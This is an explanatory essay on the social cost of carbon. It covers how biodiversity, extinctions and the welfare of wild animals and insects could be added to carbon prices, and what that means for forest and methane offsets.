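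*Database for the meta-analysis of the social cost of carbon (v2025.0)* (Tol, 2024) lists 14,143 estimates with a mean of $402 per tonne of carbon, which readers can mistake for a figure per tonne of carbon dioxide. Burning a tonne of carbon produces about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the mean is about $110 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Only 1.3% of the estimates imply that emissions do more good than harm.

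The highest recent figures come from studies of global rather than national temperature. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, Bilal and Känzig (2026) used natural swings in global temperature to estimate that 1 °C of warming lowers world output by more than 20% in the long run, which they conclude is about ten times the damage economists had estimated before. Earlier work compared hot and cool years within each country. Bilal and Känzig argue that global temperature is a better guide to extreme weather, which would explain why the earlier estimates were lower.

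### The official American figure

The US government has no official figure today for the cost of a tonne of carbon. According to the journalist Friedman, economists in the Obama administration put it at $42, the first Trump administration lowered it to less than $5, and under President Biden it rose to $190. Most of the drop under Trump came from counting only harm inside the United States and from using higher discount rates.

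On 5 May 2025 Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* that the government would no longer maintain a uniform estimate of the cost of carbon emissions. Clark (2025) expects that agencies will have to put a money value on emissions in "few to none" of their cases. Where a law requires them to consider emissions, he told them to do the minimum and look only at effects within the United States unless the law requires more. This is even narrower than human-only welfarism, because it gives no weight to most of the people American emissions harm.

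Clark's reason is that the estimates are too uncertain and would mislead the public. They are very uncertain, but leaving them out has the same effect as setting the cost at zero. If a rule costs industry $1 billion and prevents 10 million tonnes of emissions, its climate benefit is $1.9 billion at $190 a tonne and $320 million at $32, the bottom of Moore and colleagues' range. An agency that leaves out this benefit will reject the rule unless the rule has other benefits. Almost all the estimates in Tol's database are above zero, so uncertainty is a poor reason to treat the harm as zero.

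The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed this approach when it proposed repealing limits on carbon emissions from power plants. Its analysis left out the likely financial benefit of cutting those emissions, according to E&E News' *Zeldin says he's saving industry. EPA documents tell a different story*. Hankins, Doniger and Levin (2026), in *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet*, write that the EPA completed the repeal in September 2026 and also proposed to declare that it has no authority over such emissions. They work for the Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaign group that is suing the agency. Some states still use the social cost of carbon. The Virginia governor's new energy plan refers to it, according to Pope (2026), in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?*.

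### What people would pay for species to exist

Even the Biden administration's $190 a tonne left out biodiversity. *Accounting for Biodiversity Loss Raises the Social Cost of CO2* (Wingenroth and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, tries to fill part of the gap. It estimates that biodiversity's existence value adds $8 a tonne, about as much as the harm from changes in energy use and more than the damage that rising seas do to coastal infrastructure.

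*Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) describes how Wingenroth and colleagues reached the $8 figure. They started with a formula from FUND that relates warming to the share of species lost, and updated it with a 2015 review of extinction studies, which raised the estimated losses. They then used a second formula to estimate how much people would pay to prevent those losses. The payments reflect people's wish for species to exist, for their descendants to inherit them and for others to enjoy them. They do not cover hunting, fishing or tourism, so $8 is only part of what biodiversity is worth to people.

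The farmer's hectare of rainforest released about 460 tonnes. At $190 a tonne, the harm comes to roughly $87,000, and existence value adds about $3,700. That addition covers only the species that the warming endangers around the world, so it excludes any tree species found only on that hectare.

Economists can measure existence value only through surveys, because nobody buys or sells it. Bastien-Olvera and Moore report that societies spend about a hundredth as much on saving species as survey answers suggest. If $8 were too high by the same factor, the true figure would be about 8 cents. But spending probably understates the value, because each taxpayer can leave it to others to pay for a species that everyone wants to keep. Kaushal and Navrud (2023), who also tried to improve the numbers in FUND, found that the main models left out the cost of losing biodiversity or covered it incompletely,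 and provided new estimates of what species loss costs.

### A model in which nature is wealth

Bastien-Olvera and Moore made a more ambitious attempt in 2020. They added natural capital (the world's stock of forests, wetlands, reefs and other natural assets) to DICE. In ordinary DICE, warming mostly lowers output in the year it happens. In their version it also shrinks the stock of nature, leaving less for people in later years.

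The stock contributes to human welfare as a minor input to ordinary goods, as a major input to services such as recreation, and through the value people place directly on its existence. Bastien-Olvera and Moore added these contributions one at a time and calculated the carbon tax that would maximise welfare, which equals the social cost of carbon when governments follow the best policy.

| What the model includes | Best carbon tax in 2020, per tonne |
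|---|---|
| Standard DICE | $28 |
| Nature as an input to market goods | $72 |
| Also services such as recreation | $133 |
| Also existence value and value to future generations | $160 |

With everything included, the best policy ends net emissions by 2050 and limits warming to 1.5 °C by 2100. Existence value and the value to future generations together account for $27 of the $132 increase, so most of the increase comes from the ways people use nature.

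The model also assumes that goods cannot fully replace nature, so people will give up more goods to protect nature as they get richer and less of it remains. For example, if the price they will pay to protect a piece of nature is proportional to the goods they have per unit of remaining nature, that price rises fourfold when goods triple and nature shrinks by a quarter (3 ÷ 0.75 = 4). Moore and colleagues found that assumptions of this kind raise the social cost of carbon by around half on average.

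Bastien-Olvera and Moore do not claim much precision. Economists disagree about how to measure existence value, and little evidence supports the numbers they chose for it. When they varied the uncertain numbers, the best carbon tax depended most on how much damage warming does to nature, which ecologists could help to estimate. When they also let governments spend money on protecting nature from warming, the best policy was to spend slightly more than 0.25% of world output a year on this and set a lower carbon tax.

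Later work has extended the approach to the sea. Eos' *With the Ocean Included, the Social Cost of Carbon Doubles* reports that a team including Bastien-Olvera raised an estimate from $51 to $97 a tonne by adding damage to marine ecosystems and infrastructure. Bastien-Olvera considers the higher figure conservative because it omits, among other things, the existence value of deep-sea animals.

### If nobody would pay

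Economists who add existence value to the social cost of carbon are counting human welfare. Bastien-Olvera and Moore list existence value among the benefits that people derive from nature, and their model treats its loss as a loss to people, even though they define it as value that arises for the sake of nature itself, which sounds like final value. The Dasgupta Review uses the same human-only accounting.

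The difference matters if people's preferences or incomes change. If the next generation grew up indoors and would pay nothing to save any species it did not use, the $8 would fall to zero. The same number of species would still die out and, to a pluralist, the loss would be as bad as before. Existence value also rises and falls with incomes, so a recession that halved what people could afford to pay would halve the estimate without affecting the frogs.

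One could defend surveys as the best evidence we have of nature's own value, with some justification, since many people offer money because they believe that species matter in themselves. But that belief can be mistaken, and others can dispute it. When economists model a person's answer, they treat it as a preference, like preferring coffee to tea, and consider only its strength. The answer also depends on how much money she has, which has no bearing on how much a species matters.

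The reply also creates a problem for pluralists who want to add nature's own value to the cost of carbon. If people's payments express a judgement about nature and not a loss to themselves, adding nature's own value to them counts it twice. A careful pluralist would enter nature's value separately and keep only the part of existence value that reflects how much worse people's own lives would go, such as the sadness of someone who loved whales.

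### A separate account for extinctions

Extinctions can be counted per tonne of carbon dioxide without putting a monetary value on them. *Calculating the Extinction Cost of Carbon* (2021), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, starts from an estimate that 2 °C of warming would raise the share of species at risk of extinction from 2.8% to 5.2%. With about 8 million species of plants and animals, the extra 2.4% is 192,000 species. Reaching 2 °C would take roughly 1,500 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide, so each extra extinction corresponds to about 7.8 million tonnes.

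On this estimate, the farmer's 460 tonnes cause about one seventeen-thousandth of an extinction. The 3.1 billion tonnes released by the loss of tropical primary forest in 2024 cause about 400 extinctions, in addition to those the clearing causes directly. The estimate is rough, and Bastien-Olvera and Moore point out that the real losses could be much larger because the underlying studies mostly leave out how species depend on each other. The estimate also gives the loss of a beetle species the same weight as the loss of the blue whale, and excludes ecosystem damage that doesn't wipe out any species.

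A separate account of extinctions is most useful for comparing those a project would cause with those it would prevent. For example, a dam might prevent 5 million tonnes of emissions over its lifetime but flood the only valley where a certain orchid grows. It would prevent about 0.64 extinctions on average and cause one, so by that measure it would do more harm than good. At $190 a tonne, however, the prevented emissions would be worth $950 million to people, so someone would still have to decide between the two accounts.

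### A limit that implies a price

A government could instead decide how many extinctions it will tolerate and then find the cheapest way to stay within the limit. *Bringing the economics of biodiversity into policy and decision-making* (2026) proposes basing biodiversity prices on targets and the cost of meeting them. The British government already bases its carbon values on its emissions targets rather than on estimates of damage.

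Suppose three measures would each cut emissions by the same amount, at $50, $150 and $300 a tonne, and each tonne emitted does $190 of harm to people. The first two are worth taking for people's sake alone. If the government needs all three to stay within its limit on extinctions, it has to price carbon at $300, which is $110 more than the harm to people justifies. That $110 is what the limit costs at the margin. It does not measure nature's value, because if engineers cut the cost of the third measure to $200, the extra would shrink to $10 without any species becoming less valuable.

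A limit suits pluralists who see extinction more as something we should refuse to cause than as a harm to weigh. Fleurbaey and colleagues note that economists can imitate an absolute rule by setting the social cost so high that it outweighs everything else. In practice, the government would choose its limit partly based on what it would cost, and so would still be weighing nature against welfare.

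### An added term with a chosen weight

Pluralists who are willing to weigh welfare against nature's own value openly can add nature to the formula. The social cost of carbon becomes (*M* + *N*)/*m*, where *N* is the loss of nature's own value from one more tonne. Unlike existence value, *N* is not part of the sum over people, so it remains even if there are no people. The mathematics is easy, and Fleurbaey and colleagues say that the method is as general as the welfare function behind it, but choosing *N* is difficult.

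If pluralists count only species and accept Legal Planet's estimate of 7.8 million tonnes per species lost, they can calculate a price per tonne by dividing the amount they think people should give up to save one species by 7.8 million.

| Sum per species | Added to the cost of a tonne | Total, with $190 of harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| $62 million | $8 | $198 |
| $1 billion | $128 | $318 |
| $10 billion | $1,282 | $1,472 |

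The top row matches the existence value that Wingenroth and colleagues found. In the middle row, the 192,000 species that 2 °C of warming would threaten are together worth $192 trillion, more than the whole world produces in a year. In the bottom row, at $10 billion each, they are worth more than fifteen years of world output, a sacrifice few people would accept. So a pluralist who takes the total seriously has to value the average species at well below $10 billion, though not necessarily every species.

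A pluralist also has a reason to discount nature's own value only by *δ*. Most of a 2% discount rate comes from *ηg*, which reflects the fact that an extra dollar matters less to richer people, but a species does not matter less when the people around it have more money. If a tonne emitted today causes extinctions a century from now, discounting at 2% a year would cut the $128 to about $18, while discounting only by a *δ* of 0.1% a year would leave about $116.

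## Adding animals to the price of carbon

A price of carbon that includes a term for lost species still leaves out how individual animals fare, as does most of the research that governments rely on. *Why Animal Welfare Is Not Biodiversity, Ecosystem Services, or Human Welfare* (McShane 2018) examines the Fifth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that reviews climate science for policymakers. The report, published in 2013 and 2014, has 3,300 pages on the effects of different policies. They cover biodiversity, human welfare and ecosystem services (the benefits people get from ecosystems) in detail, but contain almost nothing about how well animals would live.

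When the IPCC discussed starving or displaced animals, it considered whether the species would lose range, shrink in number or die out. In one passage it described fish that struggle to navigate or to tell predators from their own kind, and noted that there was no evidence of such effects lasting on evolutionary timescales. McShane points out that this doesn't make things any better for the fish. In its chapters about people, by contrast, the IPCC considered injury, hunger, anxiety and the grief of seeing one's land damaged.

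McShane found two exceptions. In a discussion of ethics, the report acknowledged that if animals have value in their own right, climate change is morally worse than its effects on people alone would make it. Elsewhere, it named the wellbeing of all living beings as the ultimate aim of sustainable development, but added that this wellbeing was difficult to assess. Neither remark influenced the rest of the report.

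The panel's coverage of wild animals has changed little since then. The Sixth Assessment Report, completed in 2023, discusses animal welfare mainly in connection with farming, for example as an advantage of growing meat from cells. Its main findings about wildlife still concern species and ecosystems.

Biodiversity cannot be used to measure animal welfare. McShane illustrates this with a university department whose members come from many countries but are all miserable. Sebo, in *Animals and Climate Change*, adds that even mass extinction might not be bad for individual animals overall, since other species may multiply. To find out how a tonne of carbon affects animals, researchers have to count the animals and estimate how well their lives go.

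### Weighing a mouse against a person

The philosopher Mark Budolfson and the economist Dean Spears tried to do this with one of the standard climate models. Economists already use a person's consumption as a rough guide to her welfare. Budolfson and Spears, in *Optimal climate policy including animal welfare, and methods for quantifying animal wellbeing*, propose using the number of neurons in an animal's brain as a rough guide to how much welfare it is capable of. For each species they calculate

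welfare = *A* × (*n*/*h*)ᵖ × *f*

Here *A* is the number of animals alive, *n* is their average number of neurons, and *h* is the number of neurons in a human, about 86 billion. The last term, *f*, measures how well the animals are doing, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best life natural for the species. The result is in human-equivalent life-years, so a value of 1,000 counts as much as 1,000 people each living for a year.

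The power, *p*, determines how steeply capacity for welfare rises with the number of neurons. The average mammal in the data has 250 million neurons, or 0.29% of the human number. At a power of 1, it has 0.29% of a person's capacity for welfare, so one year of human life is worth about 344 years of mammal life. At a power of 2, the fraction is squared, and one human year equals almost 120,000 mammal-years. For insects, with about 100,000 neurons each, the figures are 860,000 insect-years at a power of 1 and 740 billion at a power of 2.

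Budolfson and Spears added these totals to the sum of human welfare in DICE, William Nordhaus's model, and kept its usual discounting settings. They measured animals' lives against an average human life in 2010 because they think human welfare keeps rising with wealth, while wild animals' welfare does not. If they had compared animals in 2100 with the richer people of that year, a mouse would have counted for more than it does today, even though its life was no better.

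### Four degrees of warming

DICE does not predict how warming affects animals, so Budolfson and Spears got estimates from informal conversations with ecologists at leading universities. They describe these figures as expert judgement from a small sample.

| Animals | Neurons each (millions) | Number alive (billions) | Change in number at 4 °C | Change in how well they fare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
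| Mammals | 250 | 200 | −20% | −3% |
| Birds | 150 | 200 | −20% | −5% |
| Reptiles and amphibians | 15 | 2,000 | −10% | −5% |
| Fish | 8 | 100,000 | −10% | −5% |
| Insects | 0.1 | 10,000,000,000 | +20% | 0 |

They assumed that the changes are proportional to warming, so that 2 °C has half the effect of 4 °C. The last column affects the result less than the changes in number do. A 20% fall means 40 billion fewer mammals, and so 40 billion fewer mammal-years each year. Multiplied by 0.0029, that is a loss of about 116 million human-equivalent life-years.

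| Animals | Change in life-years a year, power 1 | Change in life-years a year, power 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals | −116 million | −338,000 |
| Birds | −70 million | −122,000 |
| Reptiles and amphibians | −35 million | −6,000 |
| Fish | −930 million | −87,000 |
| All vertebrates | −1.2 billion | −0.6 million |
| Insects | +2.3 trillion | +2.7 million |

At a power of 1, the extra insects are worth about 300 times as much as all 7.4 billion people, and the losses of other animals hardly affect the total. At a power of 2, insects and vertebrates together gain about 2 million life-years, which is 0.03% of the human total and too little to matter. The decline in the surviving vertebrates' welfare adds 0.5 billion life-years to the losses at a power of 1 and 0.1 million at a power of 2.

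With an intermediate power of 1.5, the insects gain 2.5 billion life-years, and with a power of about 1.4 they gain as many as all of humanity has. Whether the effect on insects determines climate policy therefore depends on a power that nobody has measured, and a small change in it changes the result enormously.

The number of insects is also uncertain. Budolfson and Spears assume ten billion billion, whereas Treich (2025), in *Animal Economics*, a set of slides for a talk, gives about one billion billion. His counts are also lower than theirs for mammals and birds and higher for fish. With Treich's counts and a power of 2, vertebrates lose about 380,000 life-years and insects gain about 270,000, so animals as a whole lose from warming instead of gaining.

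### What happened to the best climate policy

Budolfson and Spears then used DICE to find the path of carbon prices that maximizes total welfare under five sets of weights. One set uses a power of 1 for every animal, and another uses a power of 2. Two more use the same powers but assume that insects have no welfare. The fifth gives no weight to insects or fish and multiplies the power-1 weights of all other animals by ten.

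The best policy varied greatly between the five. At a power of 2, insects counted but did not dominate the calculation. At a power of 1 they could dominate it, which weakens the case for cutting emissions because an increase in insects counts as a benefit of warming. Budolfson and Spears conclude that, within the range of values people commonly defend, the weight given to animals affects the best policy much more than any other known factor, including the discount rate. This is a strong claim because halving the discount rate can nearly quadruple the cost of a tonne.

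In *Public Policy, Consequentialism, the Environment, and Nonhuman Animals*, Budolfson and Spears (2020) reply to a worry they attribute to Sebo. If insects benefit from warming and their welfare has any positive value, their sheer numbers may imply that we should do nothing about climate change. The results at a power of 2 show that giving insects some weight does not by itself imply this. Budolfson and Spears also suggest that a power of about 2 matches ordinary intuitions about how much animals matter. But people's intuitions about insects are partly intuitions about whether insect numbers could justify doing nothing about climate change, so choosing a power because it stops insects from dominating does not show that insects matter so little.

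Maximising average welfare instead of the total would also stop insects from dominating, but Budolfson and Spears reject this. In their example, one more beetle comes into existence, with a life slightly better than other beetles have, and nobody else's life gets worse. The average for beetles rises, but the average for all species together can fall, because larger animals raise it above the new beetle's welfare. Averaging over all animals would then count the beetle's good life as a change for the worse.

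### If the insects' lives are bad

Under the formula, no life can be worse than nothing, because *f* cannot fall below zero. Budolfson and Spears suggest setting it at 1 for wild species in many cases. They argue that *f* will vary much less than the number of animals, because wild populations tend to grow to the limits of their environment. This is a good reason to hold *f* constant, but not at 1. If populations grow until food runs short, a low value seems more likely. With an *f* of 0.1, the insects' gain at a power of 1 would shrink to 230 billion life-years.

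If *f* is negative, more insects make the world worse, so the growth in their numbers that counted as a benefit of warming becomes a harm. Writers such as Oscar Horta, who hold that suffering prevails in nature, would expect *f* to be negative because most insects die very young.

Suppose that a year of human life is worth $100,000. The IPCC's central estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45 °C. If the vertebrates' lives are good, each extra tonne takes about 0.00013 human-equivalent life-years from them every year at a power of 1, a loss worth $13. At a discount rate of 2%, this adds up to about $560 over a century. The table repeats the calculation under other assumptions. It counts only changes in the number of animals and treats bad lives as exactly as bad as good lives are good. A minus sign means that warming benefits animals overall.

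| Vertebrates' lives | Insects' lives | Added to the cost of a tonne, power 1 | Added to the cost of a tonne, power 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | −$1.1 million | −$1.04 |
| Good | Bad | +$1.1 million | +$1.58 |
| Bad | Bad | +$1.1 million | +$1.04 |
| Good | Insects feel nothing | +$560 | +$0.27 |
| Bad | Insects feel nothing | −$560 | −$0.27 |

An average American petrol car emits a tonne of carbon dioxide in about three months. At a power of 1, those three months of driving do more than a million dollars' worth of good in the top row and more than a million dollars' worth of harm in the next. No government could base a carbon tax on either figure. In the power-2 column, every number is tiny compared with the $190 of harm to people that the Biden administration's economists calculated.

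People who think that only suffering counts do not need to decide whether insects' lives are good on balance. If insects can suffer at all, more insects means more suffering, so the third row of Budolfson and Spears's table applies to strict negative utilitarians whatever pleasures insects may have. On the guesses in that table, this makes warming worse. They must also count the loss of mammals and birds as a benefit, and if insects feel nothing, that benefit is the only one of these effects left to count.

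Budolfson and Spears leave out a separate term for species, but pluralists can include one alongside animals' welfare. A pluralist who values the average species at $1 billion adds about $128 a tonne for extinctions. That is far more than animals' welfare adds at a power of 2. At a power of 1, if insects can feel, the species term would hardly affect the total, and insects' welfare would determine almost all of a pluralist's climate decisions.

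### One American's emissions

Brian Tomasik made a simpler calculation about individuals on the website Reducing Suffering. In 2012 the average American emitted 16.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, out of a world total of 34.5 billion. Tomasik supposes that climate change alters the number of wild animals by 2% and that each year's emissions add one year of those effects. With a million million mammals in the world, one American's emissions for a year then create or prevent

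(16.4 ÷ 34.5 billion) × 2% × 1,000 billion ≈ 10 mammal-years.

With a billion billion insects, the same formula gives about 10 million insect-years. Tomasik thinks the one-year assumption probably makes these figures too low, because carbon dioxide can keep warming the planet for millennia. Many insects live for less than a year, so an insect-year can include tens or hundreds of deaths soon after hatching. The 2% is Tomasik's assumed average, not a measurement, and could stand for equal chances of a 7% rise and a 3% fall.

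Budolfson and Spears's weights give a sense of how much this might matter. The 10 million insect-years attributed to one person's emissions in a single year equal nearly 12 years of human life at a power of 1, but only about 7 minutes at a power of 2. The 10 mammal-years equal about 11 days at a power of 1 and 44 minutes at a power of 2, so the mammals count for more than the insects at the higher power.

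Tomasik does not know whether the emissions create animals or prevent them. Some evidence suggests that warming increases animal numbers. Insects in cool regions develop faster and survive winter better when temperatures rise, and warm-climate species can have more generations a year. Some silkworms go through as many as eight life cycles a year in the tropics, compared with one in Europe. As Arctic sea ice has retreated, plankton there have become about 20% more productive.

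Other evidence points to decline. Four climate models predicted that the oceans' plant plankton would produce 2% to 20% less food by 2100 than before industrialisation. Many tiny animals depend on that food, and by some estimates they outnumber insects. In the northern North Sea, the summer biomass of one important species among them halved within about thirty years. Droughts and floods can also reduce plant growth on land.

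Sebo adds that warming might favour animals that can live almost anywhere over specialists. More speculatively, it might also favour short-lived animals with many young over long-lived ones with few, which could increase the number of early deaths even if the total number of animals stayed the same.

After reviewing such evidence, Tomasik thinks climate change is about as likely to increase animal suffering over the next few centuries as to reduce it. He still favours cutting emissions where practical, because many people care about preventing climate change and because climate change could make international cooperation harder.

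For someone who accepts a power of 1 and acts on expected value, the effects on animals cancel out only if the odds of harm and benefit are almost exactly even. Suppose there is a 50.1% chance of an extra million dollars of harm a tonne and a 49.9% chance of an equal benefit. The expected harm is about $2,000 a tonne, more than ten times the $190. Nobody can judge the odds that finely, so an exact expected value would be mostly guesswork. Tomasik's approach of falling back on reasons that do not depend on the insects is more sensible.

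### Are neurons the right measure?

The power matters so much because it turns neuron counts into moral weights, but neuron counts may be the wrong starting point. The African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human. At a power of 1, a year of an elephant's life would be worth three years of a person's, and at a power of 2, nine years. Nearly all of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. Treich and others avoid this result by counting only neurons in the forebrain, but this relies on a judgement about which parts of the brain matter for welfare.

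In *Quantifying Animal Well-Being and Overcoming the Challenge of Interspecies Comparisons*, Budolfson and Spears call the total number of neurons an overly simple illustration that might still be useful when an analysis lumps billions of animals into a few groups. For closer comparisons they suggest more complex measures, which could include stress hormones, social behaviour and neurons like those of the neocortex. They also note that someone who believes in rights can use such welfare weights by first ruling out certain acts, then comparing welfare only among the remaining options.

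Bilal, Pinardon-Touati and Walsh (2026), in *The Intrinsic Valuation of Biodiversity Loss*, estimate how animals' mental abilities rise with neuron count, instead of choosing an exponent, and use the result to put a number on sentience. They calculate that the total sentience of the animals lost over the past half century is at least 10,000 times as large as the gain from human population growth, and that including the benefits of economic growth to people makes little difference. The loss therefore outweighs the human gains unless animals' sentience is given about one ten-thousandth of the weight of humans' or less.

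This is an improvement in that it replaces some of the guesswork with evidence, but the evidence is about how well animals do in tests. According to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How much can you consistently care about animal welfare?* (2026), Bilal and colleagues argue that test performance gives a cautious lower bound on sentience under plausible assumptions about the brain. Those assumptions are doubtful for pain. A crow's ability to solve puzzles that a cow cannot does not show that a broken leg hurts the cow less.

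Bilal and colleagues also treat the disappearance of an animal as a loss of welfare. This assumes, as Budolfson and Spears's main calculation does, that animals' lives are good overall. If most of those lives are bad, the ratio of 10,000 to one would measure how much suffering the decline has prevented.

Other researchers ask people to choose between helping animals of one species and helping animals of another, or count how many relevant mental capacities a species has. The surveys reflect what citizens think, but respondents have no experience of being the animals they compare. A list of capacities uses more information about each animal than a neuron count does, though someone must still decide how much each capacity matters and what to do when scientists have not studied a species. *Weighing Animal Welfare*, edited by the philosopher Bob Fischer, starts from the problem that there is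 no accepted method for comparing welfare across species.

### Using the weights before anyone agrees on them

Budolfson and Spears propose a sensitivity test so that governments do not need to pick one set of weights. Analysts run the same model with several defensible sets and see whether the advice changes. Economists already do this with discount rates, on which they also disagree. If the advice is the same under every set, the disagreement about animals does not matter for that decision. If it changes, officials know that it depends on how animals are weighted.

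Suppose a policy cuts emissions for $200 a tonne and prevents $190 of harm to people per tonne. It is worth adopting only if it also does at least $10 of good for animals. If insects feel nothing and vertebrates' lives are good, the gain for animals is $560 at a power of 1, $9 at a power of 1.5 and 27 cents at a power of 2. The policy is therefore worth adopting if the right power is anywhere up to a little below 1.5. A policy that prevents the same harm to people for $150 a tonne is worth adopting at every power, because the benefit to people alone exceeds its cost.

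Budolfson and Spears's own test gives animal lives either positive weight or none. If it also allowed for bad lives, warming could harm or benefit mammals and birds, and extra insects could count as a gain or a loss. At a power of 1, the test would then give no guidance on climate policy. That is discouraging for anyone who wants a carbon price, but it helps scientists choose what to study, because learning whether insects feel anything would change the answer far more than a better count of mammals would.

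Decisions about fewer species are often easier. Treich's slides include an estimate for Project Isabela, a campaign that began in 1997 to restore the habitat of giant tortoises in the Galápagos Islands. Hunters killed at least 140,000 goats, 18,000 pigs and 1,000 donkeys. Treich assumes that each goat lost six years of good life, and uses forebrain neurons to value a goat's year at 2% of a person's. At about €146,000 for a year of human life, the goats lost

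140,000 × 6 × 0.02 × €146,000 ≈ €2.5 billion.

Including the pigs and donkeys brings the total to over €2.7 billion, far above the project's financial cost of $10.5 million. If we square the weights, as in Budolfson and Spears's calculation with a power of 2, the total falls to about €56 million, still several times the financial cost. With either weighting, harm to the animals was a large part of the project's total cost.

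The result is much less certain if the goats had bad lives. Treich gives them the highest possible welfare score, although many goats on a crowded island might have been hungry. His calculation also leaves out the tortoises and other animals that benefited from the restoration. Pluralists could not judge whether the killing was justified from animal welfare alone, even if the sum were complete, because they also value the survival of the tortoises as a species.

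Some officials could take animals into account without assigning weights to their welfare. The Guarini Center (2023), an environmental law centre at New York University, and the university's wild animal researchers asked the White House office that reviews regulations to let agencies consider animals for their own sakes. They imagined two rules with nearly equal benefits to people, one of which is worth a dollar more but causes extreme suffering to 30 million cardinals. An agency could choose the other rule without knowing what a cardinal's pain is worth, so long as the pain of 30 million birds matters more than a dollar.

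They admitted that high-quality comparisons between species were not yet feasible, and asked agencies at least to describe effects on animals in words. This modest request would help most when the options benefit people almost equally. It would help little with carbon, because nobody knows whether warming is good or bad for animals overall. The same office has also since told agencies to stop putting a price on carbon emissions in nearly all cases.

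Researchers are still trying to improve the estimates. *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions* (Dusel and Wieck, 2025) gives analysts a step-by-step checklist for including animals. Budolfson, Espinosa, Fischer, Treich and colleagues argue that policymakers ignore animal welfare partly because they lack a common scale for measuring effects on people and animals.

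Treich is now leading a larger project on this problem, according to *Sentientist Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2024), a summary from the French national research agency (ANR). The agency is funding it with €555,238 over five years from December 2024. The team plans to build a welfare score for animals, compare ways of weighting species, study how to add up the welfare of many species, and apply the results to environmental, food and health policies.

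The planned score runs from 0, for a life no better than death, to 1, for the best possible welfare. It resembles the scale health economists use to compare medical treatments, and it should work well for policies that make decent lives better or worse. But a scale that stops at zero cannot represent a life worse than death. The team would have to extend it below zero to apply it to climate change, because the largest numbers in the calculation change sign if insects' lives are bad.

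## Offsets, forests and food under each account

A carbon offset is a payment for cutting or storing emissions elsewhere, to balance one's own. After a long flight, a passenger can pay someone to protect a forest, plant trees, burn the methane that leaks from a rubbish tip or pull carbon dioxide out of the air. Sellers price all of these by the tonne of emissions cut or stored. But the methods affect land, animals and nearby people differently, and the four accounts disagree about how much those side effects matter.

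### Four ways to save a tonne

Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air and store it in rock need little land and disturb few animals, so they are a good baseline for comparison. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $190 of harm to people, permanently capturing a tonne is worth about $190 under each account, apart from the effects of a cooler climate on animals and species.

Protecting rainforest can be worth more than that even to welfarists who count only humans, because forests cool the surrounding area. Clearing 5,600 hectares of tropical forest causes about one extra heat death a year. Protecting that much forest for thirty years prevents about 30 deaths and keeps 2.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air. If economists value each prevented death at $1 million, the cooling adds about $12 a tonne. But the families who wanted the land for pasture lose food and income, which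 could easily exceed $12 a tonne.

Forests can also burn, or farmers may clear them under a later government. If that happens after thirty years, the buyer has delayed the emission but not prevented it. At a discount rate of 2%, a thirty-year delay is worth $85 of the $190, assuming that a tonne does the same harm whenever it is emitted. Most economists expect later tonnes to do more harm, which makes the delay worth less. The forest may also never have been in danger, or the farmer may clear the next hectare instead. In either case the climate gains nothing, although a pluralist might still be glad if the protected hectare held the last trees of a species and the next one did not.

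Pluralists also value the forest itself. If someone would pay $46,000 to keep a hectare standing for its own sake, that adds $100 to each of its 460 tonnes, raising the value of a tonne saved there from $190 to $290. A plantation of a single fast-growing species, such as eucalyptus, can lower the value of a tonne. If it stores 200 tonnes a hectare but replaces wild grassland that the same person values at $20,000 a hectare, each tonne is worth only $90. On worn-out farmland, where the plantation would destroy nothing she values, each tonne would be worth $190.

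Burning waste methane does not alter any land. Over a century, methane warms the climate about 28 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, so turning it into carbon dioxide prevents most of the warming. The source of the methane should still matter to sentientists. If it comes from a pig farm's manure pits, the offset payment makes the farm more profitable and may lead to more pigs.

The table compares a tonne saved by each method with a tonne captured from the air.

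| Method | Human-only welfarists | Sentientist welfarists | People with suffering-focused views | Pluralists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting rainforest | Worth more, unless farmers lose a lot | More if wild lives are good, less if they are bad | Usually less | More |
| Single-species plantation | Depends on timber, water and lost farmland | Depends on which animals it replaces | More if it holds fewer animals than before | Less on wild land, the same on poor farmland |
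| Burning waste methane | About the same | The same, unless it helps factory farms | The same, with the same exception | About the same |

Price matters too. If capturing a tonne costs $500 and protecting enough forest to save one costs $20, then $500 buys one tonne of capture or 25 tonnes of forest carbon. Forest protection does more good for the money unless its side effects do more than about $180 of harm per tonne. Brian Tomasik's calculation about insects suggests that side effects of that size might not be as rare as most people would expect.

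### The insects in a hectare of forest

Tomasik favours cutting emissions but opposes offsets that preserve forests. On Reducing Suffering, he considers a charity that protects rainforest and assumes that each hectare stores 800 tonnes of carbon dioxide. He supposes a 55% chance that climate change will raise insect numbers by 5% and a 45% chance that it will lower them by 5%, which gives an expected rise of 0.5%. He also assumes that a year of world emissions, 34.5 billion tonnes, adds one year of these effects. With a billion billion insects in the world, saving the hectare avoids

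(800 ÷ 34.5 billion) × 0.5% × 1 billion billion ≈ 100 million insect-years.

But insects also live in the forest. Tomasik supposes that a hectare of rainforest holds 20 million more of them than the same land after clearing, and thinks this figure is probably too low. After five years, the standing forest has added as many insect-years as its stored carbon has prevented, and each year after that adds 20 million more. For someone who thinks insects' lives are bad, the offset then does more harm than good.

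Most of these numbers are guesses, and Tomasik says so. The table changes one at a time.

| Change | Insect-years avoided by storing the carbon | Years until the forest cancels them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | 5 |
| The hectare stores 460 tonnes | 58 million | 3 |
| The forest has 200 million more insects | 100 million | Half a year |
| Warming is equally likely to raise or lower insect numbers | None | None |
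| Each year's emissions affect insects for 100 years | 10 billion | 500 |
| Cleared land has as many insects as forest | 100 million | Never |

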